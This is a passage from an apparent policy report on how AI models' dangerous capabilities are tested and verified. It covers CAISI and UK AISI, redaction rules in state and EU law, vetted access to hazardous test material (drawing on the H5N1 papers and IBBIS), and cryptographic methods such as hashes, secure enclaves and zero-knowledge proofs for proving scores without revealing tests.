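The centre is small for its task. The Associated Press puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer includes a government loan and puts the total at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the British figure. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends roughly $80–90 million a year, though most of the leading developers are American. A bill in the House of Representatives would write CAISI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

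The centre still publishes work on how to measure danger. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark produced in partnership with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. Critics of trials such as Anthropic's and Active Site's can therefore influence the design of future trials, even if they never learn what the centre found when it tested a particular model.

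Meanwhile the administration has been relying more on the companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes an accord between the White House and six developers, and a new task force to carry it out. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. By November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

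### The case for a secret test

There are good reasons to keep a hacking benchmark secret. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order but explains that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also prevents developers from training their models on the test. If the NSA builds tasks from unfixed software flaws, publishing those tasks would be reckless.

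These reasons for secrecy apply less to the scores than to the tasks. CAISI has published hacking scores in its own reports without listing any unfixed flaws. The test on which Mythos Preview scored 57% uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and every task includes the patch for its flaw.

The government's choices about what to publish also fit poorly with a policy based on hazard alone. CAISI reported publicly that GLM-5.2 was probably the best openly available model for hacking when it came out, and that it did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker, who can download that model and run it privately, would find this more useful than a low score for an American model whose developer can block users. Defenders also benefit from knowing about GLM-5.2, and CAISI could download and test it without the developer's permission. But helping defenders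 would also be a reason to publish more about American models, so commercial confidentiality or rivalry with China may explain the pattern better than hazard does.

Critics also object to the NSA's combination of roles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the NSA's director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, with "no outside validation". The order's wording is ambiguous, and three agencies share responsibility for developing the benchmark, but nobody outside the government has a formal role in checking it. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Developers' staff who lack clearances may not learn how a model performed.

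Members of Congress with access to classified material can still ask for briefings on the results, but few of them could tell whether a benchmark was any good. The NSA might label harmless models as dangerous if it made the tasks too easy, or miss a dangerous model if it allowed too little computing time. Anthropic's critics found faults of this kind in its biological tests because the company had published enough for them to notice. Only a small group of officials could check the NSA's tests in the same way.

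### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a way to get a second opinion without publishing the test. Under the proposal, by Mingyan Liu, the Defense Department would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These non-profit organisations work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

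These centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities, and have worked with the agencies that run the new process. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. An assessor would sit between the developer and the government, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the way federal agencies approve cloud computing services. She accepts that the arrangement would take extra time and money, but thinks the existing contracts would keep the cost manageable.

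Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would help make early access fairer, but it wouldn't help with disputes about what a model can do.

The main weakness is that the assessors, though independent of the developers, would depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the agency whose work they would be checking. METR's critics make a similar complaint about its relationship with Anthropic. A research centre that embarrassed the NSA might worry about its next contract, although these arrangements usually last for years and the government is partly paying for a centre's reputation for candour.

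A second assessor is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the NSA's test wrongly clears one dangerous model in ten, and so does the research centre's. If their errors are unrelated, both will clear only one dangerous model in a hundred. If the centre reruns the NSA's tasks in the same way, it will probably miss the same models, and both will still clear close to one in ten. So the second assessor should write some of its own tasks and choose how to elicit the model's capabilities.

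The idea could extend to weapons tests, but finding an independent assessor would be harder. Los Alamos and Livermore, which are also federally funded research centres, have more expertise in nuclear weapons than almost anyone, but they work for NNSA, which ran the tests of Claude. A panel that included cleared scientists who had retired from the laboratories, or who worked for the Defense Department, would be somewhat more independent. The choice is much wider for biology because many specialists work in universities and much of the relevant evidence isn't classified.

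The public would gain most from any of these arrangements if the assessor could publish a short unclassified statement on whether it agreed with the agency and how thoroughly it had checked. Without that statement, the second opinion would improve the government's decision but would not help outsiders judge it.

### How Britain does it

The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release but has no power to block them. In 2024 it said it would publish a selection of its results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It works closely with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and Transformer describes it as more influential than CAISI.

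Much of what the public learns about government testing comes from the developers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable describe several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British testers do better work, and they have more than three times as many staff. But CAISI may also have found weaknesses and kept them within the government.

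This practice lets the developer fix a weakness before anyone announces it, and readers learn that an outsider found something the company had missed. But the developer writes the report and decides how to describe the finding. Someone who sees only the company's summary can't tell whether the institute had a harsher view or how many problems it found. The institute could fix this by publishing its own short statement alongside each model report, as SecureBio does.

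The institute also publishes under its own name. Besides the joint assessment of Kimi K3, it issued technical guidance in October. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reports that the guidance covered gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate their models. British practice is therefore more open than the American administration's has been since June, but the institute doesn't regularly tell the public how much each new model could help someone make a weapon.

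### What the law requires of a redaction

Legislators can also require developers to explain what they have removed, and can give officials the right to see the removed material. The table compares three sets of rules. The New York entry shows the bill as the legislature passed it in June 2025, before the governor negotiated changes.

| Rules | What a developer may remove from the published text | What it must explain | Who sees the full text |
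| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Whatever it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | The character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | No official routinely, but the developer must keep it for five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, original bill | Similar material, and private information about employees or customers | Nothing specific | The attorney general and state homeland security officials, on request, except where federal law forbids it |
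| The EU's code of practice | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Nothing specific | The European Commission's AI Office, except where national security law forbids it |

Since January 2026, California's law has required the largest developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also explain any redactions, which should make it harder to withhold a trade secret by claiming that its publication would endanger the public. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

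The rule has a large gap, however, because the law requires only a summary. A developer that leaves its 33 weapons questions out of the summary has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. The duty to keep the full text for five years likewise covers only what the developer cut from the document, not the transcripts and answer keys behind it.

New York's original bill would have closed part of that gap. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. Officials could also have asked for a nearly complete copy of the developer's safety plan. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law. The amended act largely follows California's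 approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European rules give officials the most information. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and most of the leading American developers have signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Signatories must send the AI Office a full report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

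Random samples make it harder for a developer to show officials only its most flattering transcripts, although the developer still draws the samples itself. A biologist at the AI Office could use them to check whether the questions were relevant and the marking fair. But the office doesn't have to publish its conclusions, so a critic may know only that it has the samples.

The exception for national security law matters most for nuclear weapons, since American law would stop a developer from sending classified findings to European officials. Anthropic also doesn't have NNSA's detailed findings, so the AI Office couldn't check the nuclear tests even with a complete report from the company.

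## Sharing hazardous test material with vetted researchers

The EU's AI Office can ask a developer for more test transcripts, but a critic outside the office may never learn what they contain. It would be more direct to let critics read the withheld material themselves, after checking who they are and having them agree to certain conditions. Scientists already get access to patients' genomes and social media users' data this way. But a leaked weapons test could harm anyone, while a leak of this data mostly harms the people it describes.

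### Setting the terms

Suppose a developer has a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and a virologist at a foreign university suspects that the marking is too generous. Someone has to decide whether she qualifies to read the test. The *Data Use Certification Agreement* for genomic data held by NIH, the American medical research agency, requires both the scientist and the scientist's employer to sign. One approval also covers colleagues on the project, including the IT director and any trainees or contractors working under supervision. That is convenient for genetics research, but the developer of a test about biological weapons would probably want to vet each reader separately.

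At the NIH, a committee decides each request for access. An AI developer has a motive to refuse its harshest critics, so an outside body should decide who gets access to its test material. If that body refuses a researcher, it should explain why and let her appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

The access a vetted researcher needs depends on her objection. She needs the questions, the answer key and the model's answers to check the marking. To check whether the testers brought out the model's full ability, she would have to rerun the test with better tools, which takes longer and needs more help from the developer.

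The material may also have to stay with whoever holds it. The *Data Access Application Guide* explains how researchers apply for data from SOMAR, an archive of social media data at the University of Michigan. Some of the data, including some from a study of the 2020 US election, is available only in a "virtual data enclave", a remote computer that researchers use without taking copies away. Someone could still photograph the screen, so a supervised reading room would be safer for test questions about weapons.

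Access also needs an end date. NIH's *Data Access Policy* for a database on brain injuries limits each approval to one year. A limit like this closes old accounts, but the virologist would still remember what she had read. If the developer disputed her findings after the year was up, she would need to see the file again to reply.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 the US government tried to set up controlled access for a much larger group of readers. Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin, had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. NIH had funded both projects but, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), did not know that the results could be misused until the scientists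 submitted their papers to journals.

The findings mattered to public health because about 60% of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died, and laboratories that monitor flu could look for similar changes in wild viruses. But the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced the advice and said the government was working on secure access for "those with a legitimate need". The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

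NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the journals would consider removing details of the H5N1 research only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories had another way to get them.

Export law was one obstacle. The United States controls exports of technical information about certain pathogens but exempts basic research that scientists share openly. The two teams lost this exemption when they agreed, for safety, to limit who could read their results, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). Showing the details to a foreign colleague could then require a licence, even if the colleague worked at an American university.

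It was also unclear who could hold the restricted details. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) notes that a federal agency must release unclassified information on request unless an exemption applies, even if it doesn't own the information. Classifying the papers might have prevented their release, but it would have shut out most of the foreign scientists who needed them. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for sharing the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

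Twenty-two people met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva in February 2012 and read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. They discussed who would control access, what criteria applicants would have to meet and whether the details could stay secret. They concluded that nobody could set up a workable system quickly. Some also thought a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out the redacted details, because the methods were not new. The group preferred full publication, after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the public.

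There was also a diplomatic problem. Under an agreement adopted in 2011, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples and receive some of the benefits of the research. If the United States decided who could read the results, some of those countries might stop sending samples.

The board met again at the end of March. Its foreign experts could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued export licences, and they had to hand back their printed copies. The board reversed its advice at this meeting, voting 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper. Its official reasons were that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation.

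Board member Michael Imperiale gave the American broadcaster NPR a further reason, in a report that WRVO carried. He said officials had told the board that a system for sharing the details with only some people would not be possible. According to NSABB's later report, however, officials had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking. CTV News reported that, according to one member, the board would have preferred to keep the redactions. Some of the 12 votes may therefore have come from members who still wanted restricted access but no longer thought it was available.

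After the board changed its mind, Dutch export controls still kept Fouchier from publishing for a time. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June. The attempt to restrict the details had delayed the papers by months, but everyone could eventually read them. In November, NSABB wrote that the choice was still "binary", between open publication and severe restriction. By 2017, no federal agency had reported using voluntary redaction under the hazardous research policy that the US government adopted during the dispute.

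This history is discouraging for anyone who wants to send hazardous details to laboratories around the world, but less so for critics who want to see an AI test. Two groups of experts read the full H5N1 papers under supervision, apparently without leaking the methods. A dozen critics might be enough to check a marking scheme, and they wouldn't need to keep copies for everyday use as flu laboratories would. A developer's test is also private from the start, whereas scientists often discuss results at conferences before anyone thinks of restricting them.

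### The IBBIS arrangement

After the H5N1 dispute, Nature's editors ruled out redacting key details or limiting access to them in future papers. Science's editors supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know them, and thirteen years later Science published a paper that had such a system in place.

The paper, by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, appeared on 2 October 2025. It showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the software used to screen DNA orders missed them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA sellers and other organisations on ways to find and fix the weakness, and published only after the fixes were in wide use. The government and biosecurity specialists the team consulted disagreed about what to disclose, and some wanted everything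 made public so that others could reproduce the work.

The team gave control of the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Successful applicants receive the data after signing an agreement with non-disclosure terms.

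IBBIS can release material more widely when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme "in perpetuity", but has not said how large it is.

| Choice | American plan for the H5N1 papers | IBBIS scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who qualifies | People around the world with a legitimate need, especially in flu research and surveillance | Scientists doing relevant research |
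| Who decides | Never settled | A committee of biosecurity experts |
| What readers get | The details removed from the papers | Data and code, depending on the tier |
| Whether material leaves the site | Never settled | Yes, after the reader signs an agreement |
| What readers may publish | Never settled | Depends on the non-disclosure terms |
| Appeals | Never settled | None described |
| When access ends | Never settled | No general time limit described |

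The endowment gives critics some protection. Anthropic can revoke METR's access, but Microsoft presumably can't stop an applicant from reading this material by cutting off IBBIS's money. IBBIS does have ties to Microsoft, though. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) lists both organizations as author affiliations. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but a critic of the original paper might reasonably ask who sits on the committee.

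There appears to be no public record of how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long its decisions take. Until IBBIS publishes these figures, outsiders can judge the scheme only by its design. IBBIS could publish an annual count of applications and refusals, with the reasons for refusal, without revealing anything hazardous.

### Grading material by hazard

In February 2026 biosecurity researchers proposed grading biological data in a similar way. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels, BDL-0 to BDL-4, are modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A dataset's level would depend on how much it could contribute to worrying abilities in an AI model, and higher levels would have stricter controls.

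RAND has drafted a two-part assessment to help scientists and funders decide whether to disclose hazardous findings. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) bases controls on the tool's risk and the type of access a user would get. It suggests that more people could safely use a tool if they sent requests to a computer that the tool's operator controlled and monitored. Jaime Yassif of NTI said the organisation would next define the risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the idea.

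None of these proposals is specifically about test records, but the same approach could apply to them. NSABB's 2012 report offers four questions for grading flu research:

- how much harm misuse could do
- how soon it could happen
- whether vaccines or other defences exist
- how much more information and skill an attacker would need

By these criteria, an answer key on pandemic viruses would need a high grade, while the marking rules for the same test might need none. Grading still takes judgment, and NSABB cited its own 12–6 split as a sign of how subjective such assessments are.

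Some AI developers already vet outsiders, but often to give them access to models rather than test material. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its models for legitimate work in the life sciences. A critic whose organisation was accepted could put her own questions to a model, but this wouldn't let her read the 60 private questions OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra. Ackerman and colleagues, however, offer vetted users the ordered list of 117 tasks behind their bacterial weapons test. The reanalysis of the Active Site trial, which depended on the participants' chats and notebooks, shows how much readers with this kind of access can learn.

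### How many readers are enough

Each extra reader might leak the material, but might also spot a mistake that the others missed. Suppose a test has a flaw in its marking, and each expert who reads the file has a 30% chance of noticing it. Each also has a 1% chance of leaking the file if she can take a copy home, or 0.1% if she must read it in a supervised room. These figures are invented, and the example treats the readers as independent.

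| Readers | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Chance of a leak if readers have copies | Chance of a leak from a reading room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | More than 99% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% | 10% |

After about ten readers, the chance of finding the flaw hardly rises, but the chance of a leak keeps growing. NIH's rule about colleagues would make the problem worse, because if 20 scientists each brought four colleagues, 100 people would have access.

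The reading room looks much better in this example, but critics would have to travel to it, perhaps several times, and couldn't easily use their own software or ask a colleague about a difficult passage. A developer could reduce the burden by opening rooms in several countries or by letting readers take home the parts with a low hazard grade.

The calculation also assumes that readers make different mistakes. Ten virologists who trained in similar laboratories might all overlook the same flaw, in which case five people from different fields would be more useful.

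### Who gets shut out

With so few places, it matters who gets them, and foreign scientists may be at a disadvantage even if the committee wants to admit them. A developer's private test was never meant for open publication, so it probably wouldn't qualify for the basic-research exemption from export controls. If the file contained controlled technical information, an American developer might need an export licence before a foreign virologist could read it. The board's foreign experts received licences in 2012, so this is possible for a small group. The developer should apply for the licences before the dispute becomes urgent.

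Requiring researchers to have a respected employer to get access would exclude some useful critics. In 2023, someone writing on an internet forum pointed out that studies of AI and bioterrorism had not demonstrated any added risk, and a SecureBio employee agreed. A committee could judge such people by their published criticism and check their backgrounds separately.

Committees may also prefer people who share their assumptions. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the 22 readers in Geneva included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that had funded them. AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012) quotes Fouchier as saying that the readers were "experts on influenza research" and that wider consultation was needed. *The WHO Meeting on Controversial H5N1 Research* asks whether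 future discussions would include people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

NSABB, whose members also included experts in law and security, had unanimously reached the opposite conclusion two months earlier. The Geneva group had some new information, so its membership may not explain the whole difference. But a developer that chose only AI enthusiasts, or only people who already feared its model, could largely determine the result. Letting critics choose some of the readers would make it harder for the developer to do this, as it would with a review panel.

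### Explaining an objection

A vetted critic may find a serious flaw but be unable to disclose it. Michael Osterholm's letter about the 2012 meeting shows how awkward this can be. He argued that by approving Fouchier's paper, the board had only postponed the problem until the next paper. To support this, he mentioned an unpublished result that Fouchier had described to the board. The board had advised leaving further information of this kind out of the paper, and CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) suggests that this was the same result. When the letter leaked, the public learned that the result existed. A strict ban on mentioning it would have prevented this but weakened his argument.

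The critic and the developer can avoid some of these conflicts by agreeing in advance on what she may always publish. This could include how many questions she checked, how many answers in the key were wrong, whether the errors raised or lowered the model's score, and whether she accepts the developer's conclusion. If they disagree about any other sentence, an outside specialist could rule on it within two weeks. If the critic removes anything, she could tell readers that she did.

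NSABB published a summary of this kind. The majority thought that the altered viruses in the two papers did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The six dissenters thought that the viruses in Fouchier's paper could spread that way and seemed as dangerous as the original strains. They also doubted that the data would immediately help surveillance. Readers could see that people who had read the same papers still disagreed about a factual question, and roughly where they differed, without learning how to make the virus.

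Some objections can't be summarised so easily. Suppose the virologist finds that the answer key overlooks a simpler way to make a weapon, so the test marks a dangerous answer as wrong. Explaining this publicly would point attackers towards the method. She could instead say that the key contains an error that makes the model look safer than it is, and give the details to the developer and a second vetted reader. If that reader had previously defended the test and now confirmed the error, outsiders would have good reason to believe the virologist.

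## Proving a result without showing the test

All the arrangements described so far require somebody outside the developer to read hazardous material, but some claims about a test can be checked without anyone reading it. A computer can confirm that a file hasn't changed, or that a score came from a particular model, while the file and the model stay secret, though it can't determine whether an answer key is right.

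| Claim about a secret test | What could establish it |
| --- | --- |
| The testers didn't change the questions or the warning score after seeing the results | A fingerprint of the files, published beforehand |
| The score came from this model answering these questions | Secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof |
| The model customers use is the one that took the test | Secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, applied to the answers customers get |
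| The answer key is right | An expert who reads it |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | An expert who knows what they tried, or a second attempt |
| A high score means the model is dangerous | Evidence about real attackers and real laboratories |

### Sealing the test in advance

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a different file with the same string.

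Suppose a developer wants to show that it didn't adjust a 33-question weapons test to suit the result. It could take these steps:

1. Put the questions, answer key, marking rules, model settings and warning score into one file.
2. Add a long random number to the file.
3. Hash the file and publish the fingerprint before the test, somewhere the developer can't change the date.
4. Run the test and publish the model's score.
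5. Give the file to an auditor, who hashes it and compares the two fingerprints.

If the developer had quietly raised the warning score from 27 to 28 after step 3, the fingerprints would look completely different. (The developer could also just publish the warning score.)

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected that a sealed file contained only the name of a virus could hash every name on a public list until one matched.

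Redacting a file also changes its hash, so readers can't check the redacted version against the original hash. A developer that planned to publish a redacted question would have to hash each part separately, with its own random number. It could then reveal the wording of the question but keep the pathogen's name secret, and readers could check the part they saw.

A dishonest developer could make fingerprints of ten versions of the marking rules and later reveal only the version that made its model look safest. A public list of every fingerprint would expose this, since readers could ask about the other nine. Anthropic keeps such a list, which it calls a ledger, for the software flaws its models find. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a fingerprint, and entries it withdraws stay visible. But the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own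 records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint first appeared on the list. An outsider who wants a reliable date therefore needs a copy of the page saved by someone outside Anthropic.

A matching fingerprint shows that a file is unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the contents were any good. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published fingerprints of security findings that Anthropic was withholding, and acknowledged in a footnote that the files "could be empty". A sealed weapons test could likewise consist of trivial questions with wrong answers, or the developer could have sealed one test and run another.

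### Running the test in secure hardware

Some processors can set aside a protected area, called an enclave, that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use one when a developer won't share its model and an auditor won't share its questions.

The enclave starts with software that both sides can inspect. The chip signs a record of that software, so each side can confirm what is running before it sends anything. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and marking program. The enclave decrypts them, runs the test and releases one overall result, along with a signed certificate containing fingerprints of the model, the test and the result. The certificate goes into a public log. A customer who later used the model through another enclave could check that it matched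 the one in the log.

This would prevent the swap that a hash alone can't detect. It would also have shown which version of GPT-5.6 Sol took a given test, because the launch version and the "railfree" version would have different fingerprints. The developer would never see the questions, so it couldn't train its next model on them.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three ordinary benchmarks, none about weapons.

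| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Score on a general knowledge test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs large models. Most of the extra expense came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. The enclave roughly doubled the cost of using that processor.

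The enclave's slowness hardly matters for a short test. If a model wrote 2,000 tokens in answer to each of 33 questions, the enclave would take about ten hours, compared with about five and a half minutes for the GPU. The enclave run would cost less than $4, which is trivial compared with paying experts to write the questions. But a single task that allowed a million tokens, like the design task Anthropic set for Claude Mythos 5.1, could take the enclave more than six days.

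Those figures are for a small model, and the leading models wouldn't fit in this enclave. Some GPUs offer similar protection, and Schnabl and colleagues thought a version built on them might cost only about five times as much as normal. But in 2025 the protection did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need. Compressing a model to fit can also weaken it, which probably explains part of the gap between 51.4% and 58.9%. A genuine certificate could therefore understate what the full model can do.

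Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker. They could run the test on chips from two makers and accept the score only if both certificates agreed, but this would put the secrets in two places. If each kind of chip had an independent 2% chance of a serious hidden weakness, the chance that both were weak would be only 0.04%, but the chance that at least one could leak the questions would rise from 2% to almost 4%.

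An enclave that releases only a score can also hide faults in the test. OpenAI's staff found the accidental hint in their protein-design test by reading the transcripts. An enclave would have certified the scores that the hint had inflated. A program can also mark multiple-choice answers but may misjudge a long laboratory plan. One remedy would be for the enclave to save an encrypted copy of the transcripts, which a review panel could open if someone challenged the result.

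### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used the technique to prove a model's score without relying on a chip maker.

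The developer converts the model into a fixed series of arithmetic steps and uses these to produce two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them. It runs the test as usual, then makes a proof for each answer showing that a model with a particular fingerprint gave that answer to a particular question. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proofs. This process keeps the model's weights secret but reveals its general design.

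South and colleagues assumed that the test questions would be public, but the questions in a weapons test need to stay secret. Mathematically, a developer can hide the questions too and prove the score against a fingerprint of the test. South and colleagues describe a custom proof that partly achieves this by revealing the overall accuracy but not the individual answers. If everything were hidden, outsiders would know for certain that some model had scored 63% on some test, but they would still need someone who had read the test to tell them whether it was hard.

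The proofs also take a lot of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. A language model needs a separate proof for every token it generates, and South and colleagues tested nothing larger than nanoGPT, a small model designed to replicate OpenAI's GPT-2. The proofs are compact, though. For a simple program that recognises handwritten digits, the proofs for the whole test took up less than 100 megabytes.

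Speed matters less for a test than for a chatbot, because the developer can publish the answers straight away and supply the proofs later. Proofs are also becoming possible for larger models. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described zkLLM, a system that could produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Leading models are presumably much larger, though developers rarely disclose their size.

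### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. They want to know that a warhead is genuine before a country dismantles it under a treaty, but the country won't let them learn the design. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", a device that measures the warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. The host country has to trust that the device won't leak its secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it. A secure enclave has the same weakness.

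*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, proposed a method that depends much less on such devices because the inspectors' equipment never records the secret measurement. The method compares the inspected item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each item to an array of detectors. The number of neutrons reaching each detector depends on the material in their path, so an ordinary reading would reveal the item's design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads the detectors with a "negative" of the reference item, which is the number of counts each detector needs to bring the reference item's reading up to an agreed total.

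Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 counts, and a genuine warhead lets 700 neutrons through to the detector at one position. The host preloads that detector with 300 counts.

| Item | Preloaded counts | Counts added by the item | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| False | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| False, with a rigged detector | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Genuine, with the same rigged detector | 400 | 700 | 1,100 |

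Where a denser part of the warhead lets through only 200 neutrons, the host would preload 800 counts. A genuine item therefore reads 1,000 everywhere, and the inspectors see a blank picture. They learn that the item matches the reference, but not the underlying figures of 700 and 200.

The third row shows how the host could cheat. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two arrays, and the inspectors choose at random which one goes on which item. If the host rigs one array to suit a false item, there is an even chance that the inspectors will put it on the genuine item and see 1,100 on one item and 900 on the other. In a presentation, Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. To get through five rounds, a cheating host would have to guess right every time, a 1 in 32 chance.

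Neutron counts also vary by chance. A count that should be 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, so a reading of 900 is suspicious but not conclusive. The researchers' simulations used a maximum of 5,000. At that scale the false item would read 4,500, and the shortfall of 500 is about seven times the typical variation. The preloaded counts must also vary randomly. If the host loaded exactly 300 every time, the totals would fluctuate less than a natural count of 1,000, and after enough repetitions the inspectors could work out that only 700 counts came from the warhead.

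A host that cheats loses some of this protection, because inspectors can infer from a reading of 900 that the false item let fewer neutrons through. Philippe and colleagues later showed experimentally that they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them, as Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports.

### What would serve as the reference item?

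The method shows only that two items match. If the reference is a fake, an identical fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, because a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

An AI developer can easily supply a reference for checking whether customers are using the model that was tested. The reference is the tested model itself, and a fingerprint shows whether the customers' model is identical to it. There is no similar reference for judging whether a model is dangerous, because no model is accepted by everybody as just capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon. Even if there were one, a new model would never match it exactly, and people would want to know which was more capable.

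A test that both sides had approved would be a better reference. A review panel that included a sceptic could read the questions and answer key once, agree that they suited the claim in dispute, and publish the test's fingerprint. The developer could then prove that each new model had taken the same test without showing it to anyone else or asking the panel to review it again.

The approval would not be permanent. If OpenAI retired its 60 questions about biological weapons, for example, a panel would have to approve a new set. The panel's approval would also mean little to an expert who doubts that written answers predict success in a laboratory, because she would want evidence from laboratory work.

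### The Claude Mythos Preview dispute

Software flaws are a more promising subject for sealed evidence because they become less dangerous once maintainers fix them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave the model only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

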